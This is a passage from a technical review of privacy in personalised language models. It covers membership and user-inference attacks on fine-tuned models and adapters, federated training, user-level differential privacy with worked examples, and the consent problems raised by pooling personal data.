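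Kandpal and colleagues explain the differences between datasets with a simplified calculation. Let α be one contributor's share of the training data, D the distribution of that person's texts, and D′ the distribution of everyone else's. Suppose the fine-tuned model matches the whole mixture perfectly, and the attacker compares it with a model that matches D′. For a text x, the ratio of the two models' probabilities is

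1 + α (D(x)/D′(x) − 1)

The attacker's score is the average logarithm of this ratio over the person's texts. It lies between two bounds:

log α + KL(D ‖ D′) < average score ≤ α χ²(D ‖ D′)

KL and χ² both measure how much the person's texts differ from other people's. The upper bound is small if the person supplies little of the data and writes like everyone else. The lower bound shows that supplying a small share of the data does not always protect someone. With 1,000 equal contributors, log α is about −6.9, so the lower bound is positive if the person's texts are typically more than 1,000 times as probable from that person as from the others. A signature with a name and phone number could be that distinctive.

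The experiments fit this account. The Enron emails contain names and signatures and came from only 136 senders, each with a large share of the data, whereas the Reddit data came from 5,194 people. To test the effect of recognisable features, Kandpal and colleagues created artificial users by inserting the same phrase into all of a real user's texts. A five-token phrase raised the AUC on news articles from 0.63 to 0.69, and a ten-token phrase raised it on Reddit from 0.56 to 0.65.

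Heavy contributors, people with unusual data and people with recognisable shared features were therefore the most exposed. Heavy contributors matter in personalisation because a few active users supply most of the data. Per-Pcs and MTA build new users' adapters from those of the most active user in each cluster. People with unusual data may overlap with those whom pooled models serve badly. Giving a minority's data more weight in training helped minorities in the PAFO experiments, but it would have much the same effect as increasing their share of the data, so it might make them easier to detect.

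Personalisation may also strengthen the signal that user inference relies on. In Kandpal and colleagues' experiments, the error on unseen texts kept falling for contributors while it rose for everyone else, and the attack improved as this gap widened. P-RLHF has a similar gap by design, because it predicts its contributors' choices far better than new users'. But that gap comes largely from the contributors' own embeddings, so an outsider without access to them could not use most of it.

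Some simple precautions did little. Training would have had to stop very early to help, because on news articles the attack reached 95% of its final AUC in the first 5% of fine-tuning. A model with ten times as many parameters was about equally exposed. Removing duplicate articles lowered the AUC from 0.66 to 0.59. Limiting each person's contribution worked better, at least for the artificial users. The AUC was 0.77 when the training data included 100 news articles from each of them, and close to chance when it included five. Such a limit suits pooling, which needs only a few ratings from each of many people. Differential privacy for individual texts gave only partial protection, since a person can contribute many texts.

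In a later study, *Source-balanced Capped Fisher*, Liu, Zou and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned GPT-Neo on 16 comments from each Reddit contributor and tested it on 16 others. These histories are about as short as those in LaMP's tweet task, which average 16 tweets. The researchers also improved how the attack combines evidence from several texts, by comparing each score with the scores of people known not to have contributed and limiting how much any one text can count.

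| Data | AUC | Contributors detected when about 5% of non-contributors are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.65 | 8.8% |
| News articles | 0.64 | 14.1% |
| Enron emails | 0.83 | 11.3% |
| Comments by developers of the Chromium browser | 0.63 | 8.9% |

These AUCs are only 0.001 to 0.024 higher than those of the best simpler method on the same data. Liu and colleagues present their method partly as an audit that a news organisation, for example, could use to test whether a developer had trained on its articles. With detection rates this low, most contributors would not learn whether their data had been used.

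Both studies used very small models and assumed that the attacker can see the probabilities the model assigns to texts the attacker chooses. Many commercial chatbots return only generated text, without these probabilities. A deployed system may also have millions of contributors, which makes α tiny for most of them. The harm from a successful attack also depends on the pool. Learning that someone contributed to a popular keyboard app reveals almost nothing, but learning that they contributed to a model fine-tuned only on data from people with a rare disease would reveal that they have the disease.

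### Whether a particular record was in the data

LoRA trains few parameters, but they may still be enough to memorise a small dataset. The rank-8 adapter described earlier takes about 8 MB, while sixteen tweets take one or two kilobytes. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested membership inference on LoRA adapters for three language models, the largest of which was Llama-2-7B. They trained the adapters on 8,000 to 10,000 news articles, chatbot conversations or medical exam questions. Their attacker has the adapter and the public base model, but knows nothing about the training data.

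Some texts are easy to predict whether or not they were in the fine-tuning data. Having the base model helps because comparing the model before and after fine-tuning corrects for much of this. The table shows the best AUC against Llama-2 after three epochs. The last column is for adapters that left out the up and gate layers but had about the same number of trained parameters.

| Fine-tuning data | Adapted model only | Compared with base model | Compared with base model, two kinds of layer left out |
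|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.735 | 0.765 | 0.620 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.687 | 0.721 | 0.628 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.689 | 0.775 | 0.654 |

Ran and colleagues considered two defences practical. One was leaving out these layers, which made the model somewhat worse at the medical questions. The other was dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each training step. A dropout rate of 95% lowered the attacks' AUC by up to 0.154 while the model's performance stayed fairly stable, but a rate of 99% hurt performance. Differential privacy reduced the attacks almost to guessing but made training much slower and the models noticeably worse.

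The fourth defence, weight decay, which penalises large weights, changed the AUC by less than 0.01. It also hardly changed the models' accuracy or overfitting, so the penalties may have been too weak to show whether weight decay can work.

More training increased the risk, and after ten epochs the AUC approached 1.0 in some cases. This suggests that private adapters trained on short histories could also be at risk, especially if they are trained for 50 epochs, as in Salemi and Zamani's work. Nobody in these studies attacked one person's adapter, so applying the results to a history of a few dozen items is an extrapolation, though it probably doesn't overstate the risk for adapters trained that long.

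Stronger attacks appeared in 2026. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, raised the mean AUC over eleven datasets from 0.754 to 0.839 by comparing short stretches of text instead of averaging over whole documents. Their attack detected 14.6% of members, compared with 5.2% for the strongest earlier attack, when 1% of non-members were wrongly flagged. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, report detecting 14.0% of members, compared with 1.8% for earlier work, with 0.1% of non-members wrongly flagged.

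The lower false-positive rate matters because most records an attacker might test were never in the training data. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 texts, 100 of which were in the training data. Detecting 14.6% of those 100 while wrongly flagging 1% of the others gives about 15 correct identifications and 99 false ones. Detecting 14.0% while wrongly flagging 0.1% gives 14 correct identifications and about 10 false ones, so most are correct. At the same 0.1% false-positive rate, the earlier attack would have found about two of the 100 texts, again with about 10 false identifications.

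Ran and colleagues note that commercial services such as OpenAI's do not return the information these attacks need. The risk is more immediate when a developer publishes an adapter or runs a model on software that returns the probabilities of input tokens. Chen and colleagues point out that vLLM, a common serving program, can return them.

### Preference pairs and soft prompts

A preference pair can be more sensitive than a published text because it combines a private request with an opinion. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an attack that links a prompt and one response to the training data from one that identifies the whole comparison, including which response the person preferred.

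Feng and colleagues compared DPO, which P-RLHF uses, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method that trains the language model on a reward model's scores instead of directly on the preference pairs. They argue that DPO overfits the pairs more than PPO does, and their attacks on two real datasets worked better against DPO models. Their mathematical argument covers a simplified case without the usual penalty for moving far from the original model.

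This suggests that a separate reward model gives contributors some protection from people who can query only the language model. It would not protect them from someone who obtained the reward model itself. LoRe and PReF keep using their reward models after training, but a basis with a few thousand numbers per score has much less capacity to memorise individual pairs than a whole language model. Feng and colleagues did not test such models or models with user embeddings.

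Evidence on soft prompts is mixed. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) reports an AUC of only 0.561 for membership inference on soft prompts tuned for RoBERTa-base, a small text model, on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. But *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) reports up to 93% accuracy against learned prompts for image models. The risk rose with more epochs and less training data, so the lower figure may not apply to a soft prompt trained on one person's short history. In the image study, general properties of the training data were also harder to hide than the membership of single records, and for a personal soft prompt those properties would describe the person.

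### Merged adapters

Per-Pcs and MTA combine parts of several people's adapters, but this mixing may not hide each contributor. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *PermDoRA*. They trained separate adapters for subjects such as art, geography and history, then merged two or three into one. They used a membership score to distinguish questions on the merged subjects from questions on other subjects, with an AUC of about 0.61 for both language models tested. A more elaborate way of merging made no real difference. They conclude that composing adapters does not provide strong privacy guarantees.

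The result applies only loosely to users, because subjects differ more clearly than most people's writing does. Some subjects may also be easier to predict even without training, which could explain part of the 0.61. Still, the result gives developers no reason to treat merging as anonymisation. Per-Pcs also has a privacy risk that merging does not address. It uses pieces from 50 identifiable sharers and stores which pieces each new user receives, so someone with that record could learn whose histories a new user's history resembles.

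### What an adapter or embedding shows about its user

An adapter can also reveal the general subject of its training data to someone who has no particular record in mind. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 adapters for a small Qwen model on 18 datasets about medicine, code, mathematics, languages other than English, and fiction. A classifier then predicted the subject of adapters trained on datasets that the classifier had not seen. Compared with 20% for guessing, it was right 42% of the time using statistics of the adapter's weights, 61% using the model's internal activations and 64% using the model's responses to neutral requests such as "Describe your morning routine."

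The responses alone were enough, so an attacker would not need the adapter. With so few datasets, the result from the weights could be due to chance, but the other two results were clearly better than guessing. Rane could also match adapters trained on different samples of the same dataset at least 98% of the time. If this holds for people, someone could link two adapters belonging to the same user even if neither had a name attached. But each adapter learned from 1.5 million tokens, about 30 times the 48,000 that the PROPER paper gives for the average LaMP user and about 5,000 times as much text as sixteen tweets. People's histories also usually mix several subjects.

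User embeddings raise the same concern. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) points out that the embedding of a person's viewing history, for example, can be more informative than the history itself. Training an embedding to predict preferences brings out patterns that are hard to see in the raw list, and some of these may be related to sensitive traits. According to *Encoded but Exposed* (2026), earlier studies of recommender systems found that user embeddings can leak private attributes. Its own experiments are on embeddings of items, such as products. An attacker can often identify the items from these embeddings and sometimes then re-identify users.

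A smaller embedding limits some of these risks more than others. Sui and colleagues note that LINEUP's eight-number code leaves less personal information to store and protect, but codes, histories and shared parts still need safeguards. The code's 16 bytes, or 128 bits, can hold no more than a short phrase of memorised text. But 33 bits are enough to give every person on Earth a different number, so a code could still identify its user. A single bit can record a trait such as being vegetarian.

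An outsider may be able to infer a user's traits without obtaining any stored representation of the user. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, studied assistants that deal with other people on a user's behalf. The attacker, such as a service provider, makes ordinary requests and observes what the assistant chooses. If the requests don't specify a diet and the assistant picks vegetarian food, first for a restaurant and later for catering, the attacker can infer that the user prefers vegetarian food.

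In tests on four benchmarks with three ways of representing users, this attack scored more than six times as high as the best of seven earlier attacks at recovering the information the assistant held about its user. It also recovered information from three commercial memory services. Filtering responses left much of the leakage in place. Stronger controls reduced it further but made the assistant less useful, because the leak comes from the same choices that make personalisation valuable.

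Li and colleagues' tests are closer to deployed personalisation than the membership studies are, because they used working products and an attacker who needs no token probabilities. However, the attack targets the user whom the assistant represents rather than the contributors to a shared component. It would work equally well on a private adapter that had learned the same preference.

### Separate data and the operator

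Salemi and Zamani kept each user's data separate and count it as a privacy violation if the model reveals one user's confidential information to another. If each adapter is trained on one user's history and used only for that user, no other user's responses depend on that history. Salemi and Zamani warn that pools of shared adapters may leak information between users, but they did not measure how much.

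Their definition leaves out the operator. In an ordinary hosted service, the operator needs a user's history to train the adapter, even if nobody else's model uses that history. The operator can therefore see whose data is in the system and what it says without using any of the attacks described above. It can also infer more than users stated. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), a study of Reddit comments, concludes that word choice, tone and patterns of reasoning can reveal parts of a person's background that they never mention.

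Using retrieval instead of training does not remove this exposure. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) notes that people who send personal context to a hosted model disclose it to the provider even if they never take part in training. The provider can then query this profile repeatedly to infer further traits without involving the user. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists places outside the weights where separation can fail, including retrieval across customer boundaries, prompt logs, caches and stored memories, and argues that a guarantee covering only the model's parameters is insufficient.

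To keep a user's history from the operator, the user's device has to do the personal training and generate the responses, or at least remove personal details before sending anything to a server. This protects people who only use the shared component. People whose data trains it need a different protection, because their data has to influence weights that leave their devices.

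## Federated learning and differential privacy for pooled personalisation

Developers can use two techniques, separately or together, to protect the people whose data trains a shared component. Federated learning trains a shared model from updates that each device computes on its own data. Nobody has to collect the raw data centrally, so this mainly restricts what the operator sees. Differential privacy limits how much the trained model can depend on any one contributor, which restricts what anyone can learn about that person from the model's weights.

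### One round of federated training

Suppose a developer wants to train the shared-basis reward model described earlier on people's phones. Everybody shares the matrix U, which turns d features into k scores, while the vector v_i of user i's k weights should stay on the phone. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, describe federated averaging, the standard method. With a personal part added, one round goes as follows:

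1. The server picks some users at random and sends their phones the current U.
2. Each phone keeps U fixed and fits v_i to its user's preference pairs.
3. The phone then keeps v_i fixed and trains U for a few steps on the same pairs.
4. The phone sends the change in U to the server. The preference pairs and v_i stay on the phone.
5. The server averages the changes, often giving more weight to users with more data, and adds the average to U.

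*Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization* (2022) suggests that private information is harder to infer from part of a model, especially if the part that stays on the device handles the sensitive features. That may hold for the finished U, but it fails for a single phone's update in this example. Let x be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The training error on this pair is −log σ(xᵀUv_i), and its gradient with respect to U is

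−(1 − σ(xᵀUv_i)) x v_iᵀ

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of v_i, even after the phone adds up the gradients from many pairs. The server can therefore work out the user's weights from the update, except for their overall size and sign, although the phone never sent them.

Updates to larger networks expose the personal part less directly, but each still depends on a single person's data. Federated learning also reveals to the server who took part and when, as well as how much data each person has if the server uses that to weight the average.

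Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. The phones add random numbers that cancel out in the total, so the server can recover only the sum. According to *Share Your Representation Only* (2023), several earlier systems with user-level privacy rely on such a protocol. But the shared representation U still reflects everyone's data after training, so secure aggregation does not protect against attacks on the finished model.

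### PluralLLM

GPO's predictor suits federated training because it is small and the base language model stays frozen. In PluralLLM, Srewa and colleagues trained it this way on the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. They used 60% of the groups as clients, the participants that train locally, and kept 40% for testing. In each round, every client trained the predictor on its own group's answers for six epochs and sent the resulting weights θ_g to the server, which averaged them:

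θ = Σ_g p_g θ_g

The share p_g is the group's fraction of all the training data, so a group with twice as much data has twice the influence.

Srewa and colleagues compared 1,300 rounds of this with 1,300 epochs of ordinary GPO training. By their measure, the federated version converged after 634 rounds and the ordinary version after 1,180 epochs, which they describe as 46% faster. But each round includes six epochs on each group, so by then the federated version had done about 3,800 epochs, more than three times as many. The extra training may also explain why the federated version's alignment score for new groups was about 4% higher. Fairness between groups was almost the same in both versions.

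Each client in PluralLLM is a whole group rather than a single person. Someone must already have collected the members' answers, so the design keeps those answers from the central server but not from whoever runs the group's client. PluralLLM also adds no noise to the updates and gives no formal privacy guarantee.

### Fairness between groups

Srewa and colleagues (2025) used these predictors as reward models to compare aggregation rules. Each group returned only its scores, and the server combined them by taking the average, lowest or highest score, or by using an adaptive rule that gave more weight to groups for which the model had performed poorly so far.

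Many of the results were nearly tied. When the model predicted survey shares and the reward was based on Wasserstein distance, the distance for the worst-served group was 0.06 under three of the rules and 0.07 under the highest-score rule. The adaptive rule did better when the model ranked the answer options. Its average score for putting options in the right positions was 0.61, compared with 0.58 for averaging and 0.53 for the lowest-score rule, but the worst-served group scored 0.45, slightly less than the 0.47 under averaging.

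Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, refined the adaptive rule. The server keeps a running average h_g of each group's past rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and gives the group the weight

α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/0.1) / Σ_j exp((1 − h_j)/0.1)

where the sum runs over all groups. If two groups have running averages of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The server then combines the current rewards r_g by taking the logarithm of the average of exp(α_g r_g). If the groups' rewards are already almost equal, it uses the plain average instead.

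APPA improved the result for the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with averaging. When three small models predicted shares on GlobalOpinionQA, the average alignment score was between 0.82 and 0.86, and the worst-served group scored less than 0.02 lower. The main exception was the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, on OpinionQA, where the lowest-score rule had the higher average (0.823 against 0.780). As in the 2025 comparison, the experiments used PluralLLM's predictions instead of real survey answers.

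Returning scores instead of data also protects privacy less than it seems to. Whoever runs the server can see which shares the language model predicted and how close each prediction came to a group's opinion. With enough different predictions for one question, they could work out that opinion, much as distances from several known points fix a location.

### What user-level differential privacy guarantees

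McMahan and colleagues call two training sets adjacent if one can be turned into the other by adding or removing all the data of one user. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. It satisfies user-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two adjacent training sets D and D′ and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means one person's data can change the probabilities less. The term δ allows a small departure from this limit, and developers usually set δ well below one divided by the number of users.

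This definition limits user inference. Let S be the set of models from which an attacker would conclude that a certain person contributed. The probability of detecting a contributor is then at most e^ε times the probability of wrongly flagging a non-contributor, plus δ. If an attack wrongly flags 1% of non-contributors, it can detect at most about 2.7% of contributors when ε is 1, and about 20% when ε is 3. When ε is 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000 and the limit allows the attack to detect almost everyone. Real attacks usually do much worse than the limit, so training with ε = 8 may still protect people, but the definition alone doesn't guarantee it.

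User-level differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from a person's whole history, whatever else the attacker knows. Protecting each example separately gives a weaker guarantee for people who contribute many examples. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* that the simplest way to convert an example-level guarantee to a user-level one is to multiply ε by the number of examples a user contributes, so an ε of 1 per tweet becomes 16 for someone with sixteen tweets. Neither guarantee shows that contributors agreed to take part.

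### Clipping and noise

To meet the definition, a developer adds two steps to the federated round. First, each phone clips its update Δ, which means shortening it if its length exceeds a bound C:

Δ × min(1, C/‖Δ‖)

No single user can move the sum of the updates by more than the limit C. The server adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum, then divides by the number of users n. A larger noise multiplier σ hides each person's contribution better.

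Take C = 1, σ = 1 and a shared module with d = 10,000 parameters. The noise in the sum consists of 10,000 independent numbers of typical size 1, so its length is about √10,000 = 100. In the averaged update, its length is

σC√d / n = 100/n

With 100 users, the noise has length 1. Each clipped update has length at most 1, so the noise is at least as long as the average of those updates. With 100,000 users, the noise length falls to 0.001. The table also includes the rank-8 adapter from earlier, which has 4.19 million parameters.

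| Users in the round | Noise length, 10,000 parameters | Noise length, 4.19 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

Privacy noise therefore does the most damage in small populations, and a small shared module reduces that damage. A shared basis that turns 4,096 features into six scores has about 24,600 parameters, while the soft-prompt encoders described earlier can have tens of millions. Yu, Naik and colleagues, in *Differentially private fine-tuning of language models*, found that private versions of parameter-efficient methods worked better than earlier private methods, which fits this calculation. Comparing the length of the noise with that of the useful update somewhat exaggerates the damage, because noise from different rounds partly cancels out while useful changes add up.

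Each round causes some privacy loss, so the developer must add up the loss over all of training. A large population helps here too, because each person takes part in fewer rounds. McMahan and colleagues calculated the total for a million rounds with 1,000 users in each and σ = 1. With a million users to draw from, ε was 8.13, and with a billion it was 0.88.

They also trained a next-word model on data from 763,430 users. Without differential privacy, it predicted 17.5% of words correctly after 4,120 rounds with 100 users each. A private version with ε = 4.6 reached the same accuracy after 4,980 rounds with about 5,000 users each, which took roughly 60 times as much computation. A developer with a few hundred users cannot preserve accuracy this way, because they don't have thousands of users to include in each round.

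In this scheme, contributors must trust the server to add the noise. They can instead add noise to their own data before sending it, but this makes the data much less useful because the noise affects every person's text instead of one average. Li, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Language Model Services*, show that an existing word-replacement method of this kind, at a moderate privacy setting, turned "I would like to eat a burger" into "It rogate calhoun to drive 25 pulitzer". Soft prompts trained directly on such text did badly even with weak protection, so the researchers restricted which words the method could replace and added a second training task.

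### Adding noise only to the shared part

User-level differential privacy cannot cover everything a personalised system produces, because each user's own model would then have to be nearly the same with or without that user's data. Joint differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting only how much one person's data can change the models everyone else receives. *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022) adopts this definition, as did Jain and colleagues in 2021. Their algorithms first learn a shared linear representation privately, and each user then fits a small regression model on top of it.

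*Private Model Personalization Revisited* (2025) writes user i's full set of d parameters as

w_i = U v_i

which is the same structure as the shared-basis reward model. The developer trains U with clipping and noise. Each user then fits the k numbers in v_i locally, without any noise.

This works because of post-processing, the property that further computation on a private result cannot weaken its guarantee unless it uses the protected data again (*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, 2026). When another user fits v_j, user i's data can affect the result only through U, and the noise has already limited that influence. The same reasoning applies to a GPO predictor or a hypernetwork. A developer can train either one with noise and send it to phones, where each user's examples serve only as input.

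The privacy guarantee does not cover v_i, so v_i has to stay on the device. Fitting v_i more carefully cannot make up for a poor U, as with any shared basis. Jain and colleagues' method is also limited to linear representations, but *Share Your Representation Only* extends the approach to networks with several shared layers.

### Measurements on language models

Chua and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-2 small (125 million parameters) on two datasets. One held Enron emails from about 18,000 senders. The other held summaries of about 180 books, and for this dataset the privacy guarantee covered each book instead of each user. The table shows perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between, so lower is better.

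| Privacy | Enron emails | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 33.4 | 27.3 |
| ε = 3 | 31.0 | 27.2 |
| ε = 8 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| No privacy | 18.6 | 24.1 |

On the emails, adding a weak privacy guarantee (ε = 8) reduced performance more than strengthening the guarantee from 8 to 1 did. On the book summaries, the value of ε made little difference to performance. With so few books, the private models probably learned little from them at any of these settings.

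In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) scaled user-level private training to hundreds of thousands of users and models with hundreds of millions of parameters. They found that when each user's examples are diverse, sampling whole users in each round works better than sampling single examples.

Preference data has also proved hard to protect without making it much less useful. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, treated the prompts and responses as public and protected only people's choices. A simple way to do this is to reverse some choices at random. But if a user makes 50 choices, each can use only a fiftieth of the total ε. With ε = 8, the probability of recording the true choice is σ(8/50), or 54%, so the recorded choices are almost random.

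Zhang and colleagues used clipped or filtered updates instead, with 1,800 users who each made 50 choices between TL;DR summaries. GPT-4 compared the resulting model's summaries with those of the model before preference training. With ε = 3, every private method won less than half the time, so private preference training was worse than none. Their own method's win rate on Gemma-2-2B rose from 39% with ε = 3 to 63% with ε = 8.

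They also prove that, in the worst case, the error of any private method for a linear reward model is at least of the order

d/√(nm) + √d/(√m · n · ε)

for n users with m choices each. The first term comes from having limited data and the second from privacy. Doubling the number of users halves the second term but reduces the first by only 29%. For the same total number of choices, it also helps to have more users and fewer choices from each. The privacy term for 100 users with 50 choices each is about three times as large as for 1,000 users with five each. In their own algorithm, the noise with ε = 3 likewise more than tripled when they went from five choices per user to 50 without changing the total. In this respect, pooled personalisation suits differential privacy well.

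A developer can also choose where in training to add the noise. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) train only the reward model privately, then use it to tune the language model. The privacy guarantee carries over to the language model through the post-processing property of differential privacy. With Gemma-2B-IT on a public preference dataset, this method outperformed earlier private methods.

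### Trusted hardware

In federated learning, each phone normally has to compute its own update. Phones usually cannot fine-tune a language model, so Augenstein and colleagues propose training their hypernetwork in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a server's processor designed to stop the server's operator from reading its contents. Phones can check which program is running there before they send encrypted data. Users then have to trust the hardware and the program instead of the operator's promise not to read their data.

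Trusted hardware protects the data during training, but the finished hypernetwork could still reveal something about its contributors. Augenstein and colleagues used only public datasets in their experiments. They say that training on real users' data would need privacy protections, and they leave training with differential privacy to future work. The noise that differential privacy adds could be a serious obstacle, because their hypernetwork learns 16 matrices for every matrix in the adapters it generates, so it has at least 16 times as many parameters as one adapter. The norm of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it would be at least four times as large as for one adapter.

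### Whether noise hides unusual users

People with unusual data are among the easiest to detect, so they have the most to gain from clipping and noise, but they may also lose the most. In the gradient for U given earlier, the factor 1 − σ is larger when the model predicts a choice badly, so users whom the shared model serves badly tend to send larger updates. Clipping removes much of this extra influence.

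An unusual taste is more likely to survive the noise if more people share it. In the example with 10,000 parameters, suppose 5% of users all push U in the same direction with updates of length 1. They move the average by 0.05 whatever the size of the population. With 100 users in the round, the noise has length 1, which is far too large for their shared taste to be detected. With 100,000 users, the noise has length 0.001 and the taste is easy to detect. A taste held by one person in 10,000 would move the average by only 0.0001, so even the larger round would mostly hide it, though it might emerge over many rounds. Differential privacy is designed to hide what is unique to one person, but in a small population it also hides tastes that a minority shares.

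Developers also have less room to correct this by giving minorities more weight, as PAFO does, because the clip bound caps every user's influence. Raising the bound for a minority requires more noise for everybody, and lowering it for the majority discards some of the majority's data.

Some private methods exclude unusual users. To reduce the noise, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm compares users' updates in each round and drops any user whose update isn't close to those of at least half the sampled users, so a minority with clearly different tastes would never influence the model. The method worked in their experiments, but the 1,800 users were probably artificial, since other studies of TL;DR used no more than a few dozen workers. Splitting the same workers' choices among many invented users would make those users unusually alike.

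Chua and colleagues tested the idea behind this algorithm on their datasets of emails and book summaries. The method reduces the noise only if users' updates differ by less than about a tenth of the clip bound. In their data, the updates differed by about as much as the bound itself, so the method offered no benefit. Both studies report results averaged over all users, so they do not measure how much accuracy people with unusual tastes lose.

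A user poorly served by the shared component could instead use a method that doesn't need other people's data. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, a large model on a server drafts a few tokens at a time without access to the user's profile. A small model on the user's device has the profile and replaces a drafted token when it assigns a much higher probability to an alternative. On a benchmark of personal questions, this method achieved 90.3–95.7% of the quality obtained by giving the server the whole profile, and the small model wrote only about 9% of the tokens. The server still receives the request and the corrected text, which in the paper's tests revealed 1.5–3.5% more about the user than the request alone.

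## Consent to the pooling of personal data

Clipping and noise limit what a shared component reveals about each contributor, but they do not show that anyone agreed to contribute. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that adapts to its users, one of whom is Ana. The company might want three separate permissions from her:

- **Personal use:** the company uses Ana's history to adapt the model to Ana, for example by training a private adapter.
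- **Pooled training:** the company uses Ana's history to train a component that serves other people, such as a shared reward basis.
- **Inference:** the company uses other people's data to work out something about Ana.

Ana could reasonably allow personal use and refuse pooled training, because she may want the chatbot to remember her medical questions without letting them be used to train weights that strangers use. Both choices concern her own data, whereas most of the data needed for inference belongs to other people.

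### Why refusing does not prevent inference

Ana has refused pooled training and has never told the chatbot what she eats, but she often asks for recipes with lentils and tofu. Among the users who agreed to pooled training, 200 make similar requests and have also mentioned their diet, and 170 of them are vegetarian. The company can therefore estimate an 85% chance that Ana is vegetarian. If she had joined the pool and stated her diet, the share would have been 85.1% (171 of 201) if she was vegetarian and 84.6% (170 of 201) if she was not. Her refusal changes the company's estimate for people like her by less than half a percentage point.

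The company would find it harder to estimate Ana's preferred answer length without any ratings from her, but it could still use the population mean as its estimate.

In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) use the term "tyranny of the minority" for situations in which the few people who agree to disclose something make the choice for everyone who resembles them. Their example is the American retailer Target, whose analysts studied the purchases of the few customers who had signed up to its baby shower registry. The analysts found the shopping habits that set these women apart, then searched other customers' records for those habits to identify who was likely to be pregnant. Barocas and Nissenbaum conclude that withholding consent protects a person less as the people who do consent come closer to being a representative sample.

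Their argument holds only if the volunteers resemble the people who refuse, and they may not. People who guard their privacy may have different tastes from those who don't, and a company cannot check this without data on the tastes of those who refuse. Pooled models also predict some things poorly, as the tests on PRISM showed. The argument is therefore stronger for common traits with clear outward signs, such as pregnancy or diet, than for taste in chatbot responses.

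To infer anything about a person who refuses, the company must also have some data about her. Target could score a customer only because it already held her purchase records. Ana cannot stop the company from learning that lentil recipes go with vegetarianism, but a law or a setting could let her refuse to have that rule applied to her requests.

### When everyone agrees and everyone loses

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models the same problem as a market. A platform offers people money or a free service in exchange for data that it can use to estimate their traits. In the model, leaked information about a person is the reduction in the expected squared error of the platform's estimate. The platform values one unit of leaked information at 1, and the person values the privacy lost with it at v.

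Take two users whose traits have variance 1 and correlation ρ. Each user's data equals the trait plus noise of variance 1. If only one user shares, the platform learns 1/2 about that user and ρ²/2 about the other. If the second user then shares too, the extra leak about that user is

(1 − ρ²/2)² / (2 − ρ²/2)

The platform has to compensate a user only for this extra leak, so the price is v times its size. The table shows this calculation for ρ = 0.9 and v = 2.

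| Who shares | Leaked about user 1 | Leaked about user 2 | Price per person who shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | – |
| User 2 only | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

Buying both users' data costs the platform 0.89 in total, less than buying the data of one. The platform gains information it values at 1.25 and makes a profit of 0.37. Each user receives 0.44 but loses privacy worth 1.25, so although both consented, both would have been better off if neither had.

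At a price of 0.44, both users refusing would also be a stable outcome, because a user who shares alone loses privacy worth 1.00. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the outcome it prefers. If users could decide together, they would refuse, which is a reason to let people consent or refuse as a group.

The market for personal data works well if everyone who values privacy highly has data unrelated to anybody else's. It can fail when their data is correlated with that of people who value privacy less. In one example, with a community of ten people who value privacy little and another of ten who value it highly, fairly small correlations between the communities make the market do more harm than good. Competition between platforms does not fix this. However, the best outcome in the economic model usually still involves a lot of data sharing, and the only people who should not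 share are those whose data reveals too much about people who value privacy highly.

How far this applies to personalisation depends on the trait. In the model, a more accurate estimate is a loss to the user, but most people would want a chatbot to estimate their preferred answer length correctly. For such a preference, v is below 1 and sharing is beneficial, whereas v may be far above 1 for a health condition. A shared component can learn about both traits from the same histories, so a user who agrees to pooling to get better answers may also help the company infer illnesses.

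Acemoglu and colleagues propose that an intermediary transform each person's data to remove its correlation with other people's before the platform receives it. This would protect people like Ana, but pooled personalisation depends on that correlation. The intermediary would have to remove the correlations that reveal sensitive traits and keep those that reveal harmless preferences, which is difficult when the same words indicate both.

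### Consent as a matter for groups

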